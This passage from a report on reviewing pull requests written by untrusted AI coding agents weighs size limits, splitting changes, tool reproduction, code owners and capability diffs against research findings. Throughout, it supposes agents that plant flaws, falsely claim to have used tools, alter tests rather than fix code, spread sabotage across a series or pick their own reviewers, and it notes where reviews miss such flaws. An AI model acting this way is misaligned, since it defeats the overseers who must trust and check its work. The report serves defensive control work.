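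The project also has to decide how to count deletions. SwitchDin, an energy software company whose guidance adapts Google's, counts deleting a whole file as one line. This is reasonable for a trusted colleague's work because a deletion is quick to read. But deleting code can remove a protection, so when an untrusted agent deletes a file, the reviewer needs to find out what depended on it.

Files exempt from the size limit should still be checked. The project can run the generating tool itself and reject the pull request if the result differs from the submitted file. It can check lock files in much the same way, and it can compare moved files with the originals to confirm that they are unchanged. SwitchDin also exempts the output of refactoring tools that the reviewer trusts. If the agent is untrusted, the reviewer should run the refactoring tool as well, because the agent could falsely claim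 to have used it.

A change over the limit can trigger a warning, which leaves the decision to the reviewer, or a block, which prevents merging until the author shortens the change or someone grants an exception. The project can also send the change back before any reviewer sees it. This is easier to justify when the author is a coding agent, because splitting a finished change can be a lot of work for a human but takes an agent little more than computing time. But the agent may rewrite code while splitting it, and reviewers then have to recheck anything they had already read.

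Some changes will need an exception to the size limit because they are urgent or hard to divide. In *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) asked developers when engineers should be allowed to commit code without review. 56% of developers in industry and 41% in open source accepted this depending on the project's needs. These developers will probably want to override a size limit fairly often.

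The agent should not be able to grant itself an exception or edit the list of exemptions. The person who assigned the task may be in a hurry for the result, so it is safer if they can't grant an exception either. Similarly, on GitHub projects that require approvals, the developer who assigned a task to GitHub's Copilot agent cannot approve the resulting pull request.

### What Google, the Linux kernel and GitHub advise

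Three widely read guides take different approaches to size. Google's *Small CLs* is part of the company's public advice on code review ("CL" is short for changelist, Google's word for a proposed change). The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* covers how contributors should prepare their work. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, from May 2026, is the only one written specifically for changes by coding agents.

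| | Google | Linux kernel | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | One self-contained change | One logical change per patch | A purpose that fits in one sentence |
| Lines | 100 usually reasonable, 1,000 usually too large | No general figure | No figure |
| Files | 200 lines across 50 files usually too large | One edit to many files stays together | No more than five unrelated files |
| If the change is too big | Reviewer may reject it for size alone | Author divides it into a series | Reviewer asks for smaller parts or a summary of each part |

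Google's figures are not strict limits, and reviewers use their own judgement. An author who can't make a change smaller should get the reviewers' consent before writing it, though Google expects such cases to be extremely rare. Google also wants tests to stay in the same change as the code they test, and larger refactorings to go in a separate change.

Kernel developers accept a large patch, such as a whole new driver (the software that operates a piece of hardware), if one line can describe it. They also warn against splitting changes too finely. One developer posted the edits to a single file as 500 separate patches, which other developers disliked. Fixes to the kernel's stable releases do have a size limit, which Kudrjavets and Rastogi give as 100 lines.

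Google's guidance and the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* differ on, for example, a change that renames a function in 50 files. Under Google's guidance, the spread counts against the change, while *Submitting patches* calls for keeping it in one patch. The kernel rule seems better for finding sabotage, because a reviewer who sees all 50 edits together is more likely to notice one that doesn't match.

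GitHub also suggests asking for a smaller pull request when the agent has no implementation plan or has left the description empty. It suggests the same when automated checks are failing and the diff changes only test files, which may mean the agent is altering the tests instead of fixing the code. If there is no plan, GitHub recommends asking for a breakdown before writing any comments.

An untrusted agent's plan or summary is not evidence that the code is safe. The one-sentence test has a similar weakness, because an agent can write a plausible sentence that leaves out part of what the change does. The reviewer should therefore write the sentence after reading the code.

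GitHub suggests a ten-minute review, with three minutes spent following the most important path through the code. Ten minutes allows about seven seconds per line in a 90-line change, but only 0.6 seconds per line in a 1,000-line one. This schedule makes sense only if most changes are small or reviewers are willing to spend longer on large ones.

None of the three organizations presents a test of whether its advice helps reviewers find more flaws. GitHub reports that when a large pull request has no plan, the agent is more likely to abandon the work or misunderstand the reviewer. That is a good reason not to waste time on such pull requests, but it has little to do with whether reviewers detect flaws.

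A rule that only counts lines can also make changes harder to understand. The documentation for Phabricator, a code review tool, gives the example of splitting a 1,000-line change into ten 100-line changes by choosing lines at random. None of the pieces would make sense, and the whole would become more complex. Phabricator's developers want to reduce complexity, and they treat line count as a rough measure of it. A project with a size limit therefore also needs to require that each piece works and makes sense on its own.

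### The largest change that developers accept

Kudrjavets and Rastogi also asked developers for the largest change they would accept for review. The median answer was 800 lines of source code, with no significant difference between industry and open source. The survey ran for a month in autumn 2022 and received 75 usable responses, 59 of which were used in the comparison of maximum sizes. Nearly all respondents had at least three years' experience.

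An 800-line change is twice the upper end of the usual advice of 200 to 400 lines and roughly ten times the size of a typical agent pull request. Reading it would take more than two and a half hours at 300 lines an hour, which was reportedly about the fastest pace at which the Cisco developers in SmartBear's study reviewed code well.

The survey measured what developers will accept, which may be different from what they can review well. Someone might accept 800 lines because asking the author to split them would mean more waiting and discussion. The questionnaire was about speeding up code review, which may have encouraged respondents to think about delays. The respondents were volunteers whom Kudrjavets and Rastogi found through social media and a few open-source projects.

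None of the open-source respondents was willing to compromise on security to get code merged faster, and 82% of industry respondents were also unwilling. They may still not have thought of a large change as a security risk, which would be understandable in 2022, when nearly all the changes they reviewed came from people.

The survey mainly helps a project predict complaints about the limit it chooses. Many developers would probably consider a 100-line limit unreasonable, while fewer would object to an 800-line limit. The survey provides no evidence that reviewers detect flaws well at either size.

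### Whether smaller pieces get better reviews

In the closest test of splitting, di Biase and colleagues randomly gave 14 reviewers a tangled change and another 14 the same change split in two. The reviewers were 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. Before reviewing, they learned the program, a game of about 3,000 lines, by adding three features to it.

The change implemented an enemy character's behaviour and moved code used by all the enemies into one place. It touched seven files and contained three planted flaws. Participants worked wherever they liked, with no time limit, while software recorded their screens.

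| Outcome | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if splitting had no effect. Only the difference in false alarms has a p below the usual threshold of 0.05. Its effect size (Cliff's delta) is 0.36, which di Biase and colleagues class as medium.

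The published figures imply that six of the 14 reviewers of the tangled change raised one false alarm each, compared with one of the 14 who saw separate pull requests. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The reduction in false alarms is plausible, but a repeat of the experiment could easily fail to find it.

In the screen recordings, reviewers with separate pull requests opened more of the related files, and all but three of them repeatedly followed chains of calls through the program or looked for more context. Di Biase and colleagues think this is why these reviewers made fewer mistaken objections. The researcher who classified the recordings could presumably see which version each participant had, so the researcher's expectations may have influenced the result.

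The experiment found no significant difference in missed flaws, but it leaves the effect of splitting very uncertain. Reviewers found 48% of the planted flaws in the tangled change and 40% in the separate ones. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of splitting on the share of flaws found runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. This is some evidence against a large benefit for changes of this size, but splitting could still produce a useful gain of 10 points or a considerable loss.

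With 14 reviewers in each group, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it was about 28 points or more. Detecting a 10-point improvement with the same reliability would take a little over 100 reviewers per group.

The change was only about 100 lines, well within any common limit, so the result can't show what would happen if a project split 2,000 lines into five or ten pieces. Both groups took about the same total time, so splitting did not give reviewers more time per line. The search formula therefore predicts no gain in detection, which fits the result.

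Two other studies used software to divide changes. *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* (Tao and Kim, 2015) examined 453 changes from four open-source projects and found that 78 (17%) dealt with more than one issue. The paper's tool grouped changed lines if they only altered formatting, if one could affect the result of another, or if they were similar edits. It divided 54 of the 78 changes exactly as three human evaluators had.

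In one case, the tool separated a few lines in which a developer had renamed a value but forgotten to use the new name in the next line. The program's tests missed the mistake, and the same developer fixed it soon afterwards. Tao and Kim argue that a reviewer would have spotted the mistake more easily with those lines in their own group. That seems likely, although they chose the example after the fact.

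Tao and Kim also ran a user study, in which participants understood the divided changes significantly better in about the same time. Di Biase and colleagues, who found no difference in understanding, describe Tao and Kim's study as preliminary and its participants as students. Reviewers who understand a change better also do not necessarily find more flaws in it.

*Helping Developers Help Themselves* (Barnett et al., 2015) applied a similar tool to 1,000 randomly chosen changes to Microsoft Office. The tool grouped each changed definition with the changed code that used it, and kept edits to the same function together. Nearly 42% of the changes had more than one substantial group. This figure probably overstates how many were tangled, because many of the changes with the most groups turned out to contain related edits that the tool had failed to link.

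Barnett and colleagues asked 20 developers about the division of their own changes, and 16 said it was correct and complete. This is encouraging, but the developers already knew what their changes were for, and the study did not measure whether the division helped reviewers find flaws.

With an untrusted agent, automatic division has an advantage over a size limit because the project's own tool, not the agent, decides where to divide the change. The reviewer can read the groups one at a time and still have the whole change, so nobody has to merge it in stages. However, both teams designed their rules for honest authors. An untrusted agent decides how the parts of its code relate to each other, so the reviewer should treat the groups as a reading aid, not as proof that they are independent.

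### Checking what a series does as a whole

Splitting a change leaves the total amount of code the same or increases it. Google and the kernel developers expect the program to keep working after each piece, so authors may have to write temporary code that a later piece removes. Reviewers have to read that code too. The total falls only if the limit leads the agent to leave out unnecessary code.

Pieces that are correct on their own can also cause problems when combined. Suppose one pull request at the online shop gives free delivery on orders of 50 or more, and another adds a 10% discount at the checkout. A customer who buys goods worth 55 now pays 49.50, but still gets free delivery if the program checks the total before applying the discount. This may or may not match the shop's terms, but the reviewer of either pull request would have had little reason to ask.

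When different people review the pieces, nobody might review the combined change. Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, advises authors to link the changes in a series and share a design document, so that reviewers can see how the work develops. If an untrusted agent wrote the series, a person should write the design document or at least compare it with the finished code.

Code that does nothing until a later change arrives is especially hard to review, because the first reviewers cannot see it working. Kernel developers ask authors to avoid submitting such code where possible, and SwitchDin asks that a new programming interface come with an example of its use. A strict size limit conflicts with this advice if the interface and its first use don't fit in one change.

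Google suggests putting features that are unsafe when incomplete behind a flag, a setting that keeps the feature switched off. The flag also gives the project a natural time to review and test the whole feature, after the last piece is added and before anyone turns it on. Until that check, approval of a piece should not count as approval of the feature.

A combined check compares the program before the first piece with the program after the last one. The reviewer runs all the tests on the final version and asks what the program can now do that it could not do before. The combined diff is about as long as the unsplit change would have been, so someone still has to look at a large change despite the size limit, although reviewers have already examined its parts.

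The combined check should not replace those individual reviews. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) found that AI reviewers caught 50–60% of planted flaws when they reviewed changes one at a time, but only 16–22% when they saw the series together with 24 harmless changes. Human reviewers may respond differently, but they could also miss a few important lines among a large amount of other code.

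A combined check of every recent change could hide the flaw, while a check of too few could leave out the part that makes it dangerous. The project should decide which changes to check together rather than leave that choice to the agent. It could start with all the agent's recent changes to one part of the program, then repeat the check for other parts.

### The cost of splitting a very large change

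A size limit can mean that a large change needs many reviews. Before its port to Rust, Bun had 535,496 lines of code. If the Rust version were about the same length, a 400-line limit would require about 1,339 reviews.

Splitting a large change leaves the total reading time the same, but each pull request also takes some time to open, understand and approve. The table assumes, for illustration, that a reviewer reads 500 lines an hour and needs 10 minutes to get oriented in each pull request.

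| Lines per piece | Reviews | Hours reading | Hours getting oriented | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,355 | 1,071 | 892 | 1,963 |
| 400 | 1,339 | 1,071 | 223 | 1,294 |
| 800 | 670 | 1,071 | 112 | 1,183 |

Lowering the limit from 800 lines to 400 adds about 9% to the total, while lowering it from 400 to 100 adds another 52%. A very low limit could therefore use up much of the time that reviewers might otherwise spend reading. The totals also leave out the combined check and time spent on false alarms. If reviewers wrongly objected to 2% of sound pieces, they would raise about 27 false alarms over 1,339 reviews.

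Waiting for approvals could be a bigger problem than the hours spent on review. If the pieces had to be merged one after another, and each took a working day to approve, 1,339 pieces would take more than five years. Google suggests that authors start the next change while the previous one is still in review, and several reviewers could work in parallel. But if a reviewer asks for a correction to an early piece, the agent may have to revise the later pieces that depend on it, and reviewers may have to read those again.

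A port to another language is also difficult to divide into working pieces. For much of the series, half the program would be in Zig and half in Rust, with temporary code to connect them. Google's *Large-Scale Changes* defines a large-scale change as a set of edits that belong together logically but cannot practically be submitted together. Google has experience splitting such changes and has built tools and working practices for them that a smaller project would not have.

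For a change like the Bun port, a project would probably do better to grant an exception and plan the review separately than to split the code to fit a 400-line limit. The project should allow at least as much review time as the split changes would have required, so that the largest changes don't get the least scrutiny per line.

### When a limit should help, and when it could do harm

A size limit is most likely to help if it leads reviewers to spend more time per line. Suppose they spend 30 minutes on a 1,000-line diff but at least 10 minutes on any pull request. Splitting the diff into ten pull requests would then raise the total review time to 100 minutes, and the chance of detection under the search formula would rise from 15% to 42%. The improvement comes entirely from the extra 70 minutes. Reviewers could also be asked to slow down, but a limit may be an easier way to get that time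 because reviewers can find it hard to tell when they are rushing through a long diff.

Splitting changes by purpose can also help, since reviewers may then raise fewer false alarms, but a line limit alone doesn't make an agent split them that way.

In many projects a size limit would have almost no effect, either because reviewers have no extra time to read the pieces of a split change or because nobody reads the changes. Most agent changes would also already fit within a 400-line limit.

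A size limit lowers the chance of detecting sabotage when the extra pull requests take time away from reading. Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes for 1,000 lines and needs 10 minutes to get oriented in each pull request. With one pull request, 290 minutes remain for reading and the chance of detection is 79%. With ten, 200 minutes remain and the chance falls to 66%.

Splitting a large change can also do harm when a flaw depends on code in several pieces and nobody reviews those pieces together, particularly if the divisions are arbitrary. Missing context may partly explain why Rahman and colleagues found a higher rate of later bug fixes after very small pull requests. Reviewers may also trust a change because it is within the size limit, which shows only that the change is short.

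A project can get some evidence of whether a size limit helps by recording how many minutes reviewers spend actively reading per changed line, before and after it introduces the limit. The time from opening to merging should not be used for this. If the minutes per line do not rise, there is little reason to expect the limit alone to improve detection. If they fall, the limit is probably too low or the project has too few reviewers for its number of pull requests.

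## Directing review by purpose and risk instead of size

A size limit splits a large change into smaller pieces, but reviewers still have to read all of it. A project can also reduce how much they have to read, or direct them to the parts that matter most. Researchers have rarely tested whether such measures help reviewers find planted flaws, so the case for most of them rests on reasoning about how they work.

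### Reproducing the mechanical parts

Many large diffs are mostly edits that need no judgement, such as reformatting code, renaming a function everywhere it appears or regenerating a file that a tool writes. If repeating those edits with the project's own tools gives exactly the agent's result, reviewers don't have to read them line by line.

Suppose an agent submits 2,000 changed lines to the online shop and states that it renamed a function, reformatted several files and regenerated one. The project then does the following:

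1. It copies the code from before the change to a machine that the agent cannot alter.
2. It runs its own renaming tool and formatter on that copy, with the settings from before the change.
3. It compares the result with the agent's version, leaving out the generated file. Any difference goes to the reviewer.
4. It runs its own generator on the agent's version and checks that the output is identical to the generated file in the pull request.

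If the tools reproduce 1,850 of the 2,000 lines exactly, 150 remain. The reviewer in the search formula has an 80% chance of finding a flaw in 100 lines in 30 minutes. In the same time, that reviewer would have about an 8% chance of finding it in 2,000 lines and a 66% chance in the remaining 150, provided the flaw is there.

The project uses the agent's statement only to choose which tools to try. If the statement is false, the lines won't match the tools' output and will go to the reviewer.

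An exact match shows that a trusted tool would have made the same edit, but not that the edit is safe. A generator turns a flawed input into a flawed output, so somebody still has to read any change to its input. A rename can break code that uses a text string to look up a function by name, so the project should run its tests afterwards. Changes to the tools or their settings also belong in the remainder.

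Tools don't always give identical results. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar et al., 2026) reports on a September 2025 meeting where 10 practitioners from eight companies discussed the security of the software that companies build on. One topic was reproducible builds, where compiling the same source code twice should produce identical programs. Few teams could do this consistently, partly because some build processes vary from run to run and tools differ between machines. If lines in a diff fail to match, review takes longer, but nothing is hidden because the reviewer still has to check those lines.

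Diff tools can also give reviewers more to read by matching old and new lines badly, so that unchanged code appears as changed. In *Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences*, Yagi and Hayashi (2024) propose letting the user point out a bad match and then recomputing the diff. They tested this on 23 GitHub projects by simulating a user who always made the best choice, and no human reviewers took part. Fewer than four corrections were enough to fix 92% of the poor diffs.

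No one seems to have published measurements of how much reading reviewers save by reproducing mechanical changes with a trusted tool, or how this affects their detection of sabotage. The savings will vary widely. A typical 90-line agent change may contain little to reproduce, and no trusted tool could reproduce a port like Bun's, because a model wrote much of it.

### Separating the rest by purpose

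The remaining lines may still serve several purposes. *Atomizer* (2026) reports that 11 to 40% of commits mix unrelated work. A separation tool uses the diff and the surrounding code to sort the edits into groups, ideally one for each purpose. The reviewer can start with any group that the task doesn't explain.

Tao and Kim's tool followed fixed rules. Newer tools use a language model to infer the purpose of each edit, but their results are still rough. In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) took 800 series of two to eight consecutive commits from 10 Python projects, each series by one author. They merged each series into a single diff and had AI agents try to recover the original commits from that diff and the code that preceded it.

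Lin and colleagues scored the agents with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether each pair of edited blocks belongs together. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones average 0. If a change had 12 blocks, the median in the study, split evenly between two purposes, a tool that put one block in the wrong group would score 0.66. A tool that moved two blocks from one group to the other would score 0.40.

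The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 running in Codex, averaged 0.46, and the other three scored between 0.29 and 0.43. They tended to group unrelated edits in the same file, or to assign supporting edits such as tests and settings to the wrong purpose. Dividing the diff by file would not solve this, because in 35% of the merged diffs at least one file contained blocks from different commits, and about 60% of the commits covered more than one file.

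A low score doesn't always mean the tool was wrong, since developers can reasonably divide the same change in different ways. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) lists 17 errors in which a commit treated as single-purpose in the answer key actually mixed unrelated work. Other tests are too easy. Lin and colleagues found that a simple separation method scored 0.33 higher on artificial mixtures of commits than on comparable real changes, so high accuracy on such mixtures may not carry over to real changes.

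Reviewers may also want to run the code after each group of edits. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents RucTangle, which was developed for this purpose. RucTangle applies the groups in order and checks that the project's tests still load. If they don't, it tries another order, then has the model revise the groups, and finally merges neighbouring ones. Every step passed this check for all 131 agent-written changes in the study. With four other methods, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the results contained at least one step that failed. The tests only had to load, not pass, so code that passes this check can still be faulty.

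Jiang and colleagues then gave the separated changes to two AI agents that were repairing faults, and pointed out the group that an automatic search had identified as the likely cause. The success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one agent and from 30.8% to 36.0% for the other. Failing tests had already revealed these faults, so the result doesn't show that separation helps find unknown ones. Di Biase and colleagues found no such gain with human reviewers. In one case in the repair study, a misleading message attached to a group made an agent repeatedly doubt a correct repair.

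Misleading text is a bigger concern when the author may be hostile. The project can withhold the agent's description from the separation tool, but the tool will still read the names and comments that the agent put in the code.

### Owner approval for sensitive files

Some files deserve a specialist's attention however few lines change. They include the code for login and permissions, the scripts that build the program and the lists of outside packages it uses. On GitHub, a project can name the people responsible in a file called CODEOWNERS:

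```
/login/             @shop/security
/permissions/       @shop/security
/requirements.txt   @shop/build
/.github/           @shop/build
```

Each line gives a path and the team that owns it. When a pull request changes a file on that path, the team gets a review request. Administrators can also block merging until an owner approves, as GitHub's *About code owners* explains. In this example the `.github` folder contains the automated build steps and CODEOWNERS itself.

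According to GitHub, review requests are based on the copy of CODEOWNERS in the branch a pull request would merge into. An agent therefore shouldn't be able to pick its own reviewer by editing the file in the same pull request. Once merged, though, the edit would affect later pull requests, so the file needs an owner too.

Listing an owner who lacks write access to the repository can turn off the protection, because GitHub silently ignores that owner (SSW, *Team as code owners*). Maintainers can check for this by submitting a harmless change to each protected path.

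The evidence for owner approval is indirect. Chromium OS reviewers who had often reviewed a file were more likely to catch a security defect in it. Participants at the 2025 summit also warned against relying on a single reviewer. An agent that had persuaded one maintainer to approve its change would still need the owner's approval.

However, the rule selects changes by file path, and code outside the listed folders can also affect who gets access to what. Listing half the program could make review less effective, because owners with long queues may approve changes without reading them.

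### Comparing what the software can do

Reviewers can also ask what a change lets the program do that it could not do before. The summit participants discussed this idea as "capability-change diffs". Harvey explains in *Measuring Least Privilege* that a capability is a privileged action, such as reading files or making a network request. An action counts whether the program performs it directly or through a package it depends on.

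For the shop's delivery-tracking feature, the comparison might show two additions. The tracking page now connects to the network, which it must do to contact the courier, and the refund code now writes files, which nobody asked for. The list grows with the number of new capabilities, not changed lines, so the unexpected file access is as visible in a 2,000-line change as in a 20-line one. Reviewers also don't have to guess the author's intent, which the participants said was very hard to infer from a single commit.

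The summit only discussed the idea, but some tools already exist. Google's *Capslock* (2023) lists the capabilities of Go packages, and Google suggested using these lists to decide what to audit or review first. Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025) lists the capabilities added between two versions of a repository. git-pkgs' *capcheck* compares the current list with a saved one and signals a failure when a new capability appears, so a project can block the merge until someone accepts the addition. The agent must not be able to edit the saved list.

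Somebody still has to judge whether each capability makes sense. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* describes a project that could run other programs, which was reasonable because its version-control library sometimes needs to run them. Capslock's output for that project also marked two references as unanalysed.

Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, compare the behaviour of old and new versions of an outside package by running the code. Their system identifies which of the package's functions a Python program uses, and a language model writes short scripts that call them. The system runs the scripts with both versions in an isolated environment. It records network connections, files written, programs started and sensitive settings read, and reports whatever only the new version did.

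The system gave a "malicious" verdict in four of five tests, which covered four real attacks, one of them in two settings. One of those verdicts is weak, because the system had no earlier version to compare against and two of the three suspicious connections belonged to the test environment. All 100 harmless packages passed, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The fifth case got a clean verdict because the program never used the compromised part of the package. That verdict is reasonable for that program, but it shows that running code reveals only what the executed parts do. For two of the attacks, Jandali and colleagues also tried loading the package without calling its functions. This exposed neither attack, although calling the functions exposed both.

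A project can continue the comparison after release. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) presents a tool for Go programs that learns which capabilities each package normally uses and then flags new ones. The tool identified the malicious package in 98% of tests with injected behaviour, against 32% for monitoring the program as a whole. A whole-program monitor has to allow network access to every package if any of them needs it.

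Cesarano and colleagues exclude flaws that weaken a check or introduce faulty logic without using a new capability. Failures to check input or control access, which were common among the defects Chromium OS reviewers missed, may well fall into this group. An unchanged capability list therefore isn't a reason to skip reading the code.

### Ordering files and tracking what reviewers have read

Reviewers tend to find fewer problems in the last file than in the first, so a project shouldn't simply list changed files alphabetically. A tool can use the links between the files to show a function's definition before the code that calls it. It can also rank files by risk, for instance by placing a file higher if it handles payments or has gained a capability. The reviewer gets an ordered list, and the tool marks each file they have opened.

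Heander and colleagues worked with practitioners to develop a design with three levels. An overview gives a risk level for each file, a second view shows the risk of each line, and a third presents single passages of code. After watching an animated demonstration, 63% of 43 survey respondents expected review to take less effort than with their current tools, and 52% expected deciding what to trust to take less effort.

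The respondents gave their expectations, and the team did not measure whether the design helps reviewers find flaws. About a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops. The team had thrown out 54 of the 97 responses because they appeared to be AI-generated.

Ranking files shifts reviewers' attention without adding any, so a flaw in a low-ranked file becomes harder to find. A second reviewer can compensate by reading in the opposite order. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers found one bug 61% of the time when it was in the first file and 36% of the time when it was in the last. At those rates, if two reviewers work independently and both reach the bug last, at least one would find it 59% of the time. If they start from opposite ends, at least one would find a bug in the first or last file 75% of the time.

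A mark showing that someone opened a file doesn't show that they understood it. The AI reviewers on CRBugBench nearly always opened the file with the bug but often missed the bug. The marks are more useful for finding files nobody has opened, since a project can refuse to merge a change until every file in it has been opened. The marks and the risk ratings should come from the project's own tools, not from the agent that wrote the code.

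### Asking agents to change no more than necessary

Coding models often change more than the task needs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured this by putting one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions, so that they knew the smallest possible repair. One function passed the tests after a single line was changed. GPT-5.4's repair also passed, but it removed five lines and added 60.

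The study counts how many words and symbols a repair inserts, deletes or replaces, and divides that count by the length of the longer version of the function. It then subtracts the same figure for the smallest repair to get the excess, which is 0 if the model changed no more than necessary. Across 50 model configurations, the excess averaged 0.195. It fell to 0.131 when the request also included an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible.

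With this instruction, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. They found the repair with less excess easier to review in about 95% of the pairs on which they reached a verdict.

Other measurements suggest that telling models to keep their edits small is not enough. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), leading models passed more than 76% of tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when they were told to change as little as possible. The problem was milder in *WebCompass* (2026), which measured repairs to web pages. The models' median repair was 16 to 19 lines, close to the human median, but they made unusually large repairs more often than humans did.

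Excess code can also be a sign that a change has failed. In *TensorBench* (2026), failed changes were larger than successful ones for every agent but one. For Codex 5.3, the median was 758 lines for failed changes and 485 for successful ones. Some of this gap may exist only because harder tasks need more code.

Training can make the habit more durable. Zhu and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to copy minimal repairs. The model then fixed 93% of functions with the kinds of bug it was trained on but only 46% of those with new kinds, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

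Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many repairs and receives a reward for each, worked better. A failed repair received −0.2 and a working one received 0.1 minus its excess, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. The model fixed 78% of Python functions with new kinds of fault, with an average excess of 0.05, and kept its general coding ability. On real bugs in Java programs, its edits shrank by about a third while its success rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0%. The model therefore lost little ability by learning to make smaller edits, but the Python functions averaged about 10 lines and no fault needed more than two lines of repair, so the effect on large features is unknown.

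A project can also remove unnecessary edits after an agent has made them. In *TRIM*, Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) tested a tool of the same name on agents' fixes for Linux kernel bugs. The tool undoes an agent's edits group by group and keeps only those needed to pass the tests. It shortened the fixes by 17.9% to 32.9%, depending on the agent, and changed the share of correct fixes by about one percentage point at most. When the researchers asked models to do the trimming instead, 3.8% to 44.9% of the attempts failed, for instance because the bug came back or the fix got longer.

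Such trimming relies on the tests, so it could delete a safety check that no test covers. In part of the study, the agents wrote the tests themselves, which would not be acceptable if the agents were untrusted.

Smaller changes save reviewers time, but they don't show that the agent is trustworthy. The measurements above come from models that were presumably trying to do as they were told. An agent that isn't trying can ignore the instruction, or follow it and still plant a flaw. The Linux backdoor of 2003, written by a human, took only two lines. Training has the same weakness, because the reward depended on the tests and the size of the edit, which gave the model no reason to avoid harm that the tests don't detect. Still, if an agent's changes are normally minimal, an edit that the task doesn't explain should be easier to notice.

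### Comparison with a size limit

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence | Reliance on the agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Getting oriented in more pull requests, plus a combined check | One small experiment on splitting, with no gain in flaws found | None for counting lines, but the agent usually decides where to split |
| Reproducing mechanical edits | Setting up and running tools | No direct measurements | None, because the result must match exactly |
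| Separating by purpose | Running a model and correcting its groups | Rough agreement with developers, no detection rates for reviewers | Some, through names and comments |
| Owner approval | Specialists' time | Indirect, from reviewers who knew the file | None |
| Comparing capabilities | Analysing or running two versions, judging additions | Good results on a few real attacks and on injected behaviour | None |
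| Ordering and tracking | Little, if the tools exist | Experiment on file position, survey of expectations | None, if the project rates the risk |
| Minimal-change instructions | Almost none | Smaller edits with no loss of task success | Complete, because the agent must choose to comply |

Only the capability tools have results on deliberately malicious code, and they succeeded on software that had started to do something new. Running these tools and reproducing mechanical edits mostly take computing time, while owner approval and size limits take reviewers' time, which was already short at the company that He and colleagues studied. It therefore makes sense to run the automatic checks first and have people review what is left.

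A project that still wants a size limit could apply it only to the lines reviewers have to read. Under a 400-line limit, the shop's 2,000-line change would pass because reviewers only have to read 150 lines, but 500 lines of new payment code would not. The raw size of a diff can greatly overstate the amount of reading.
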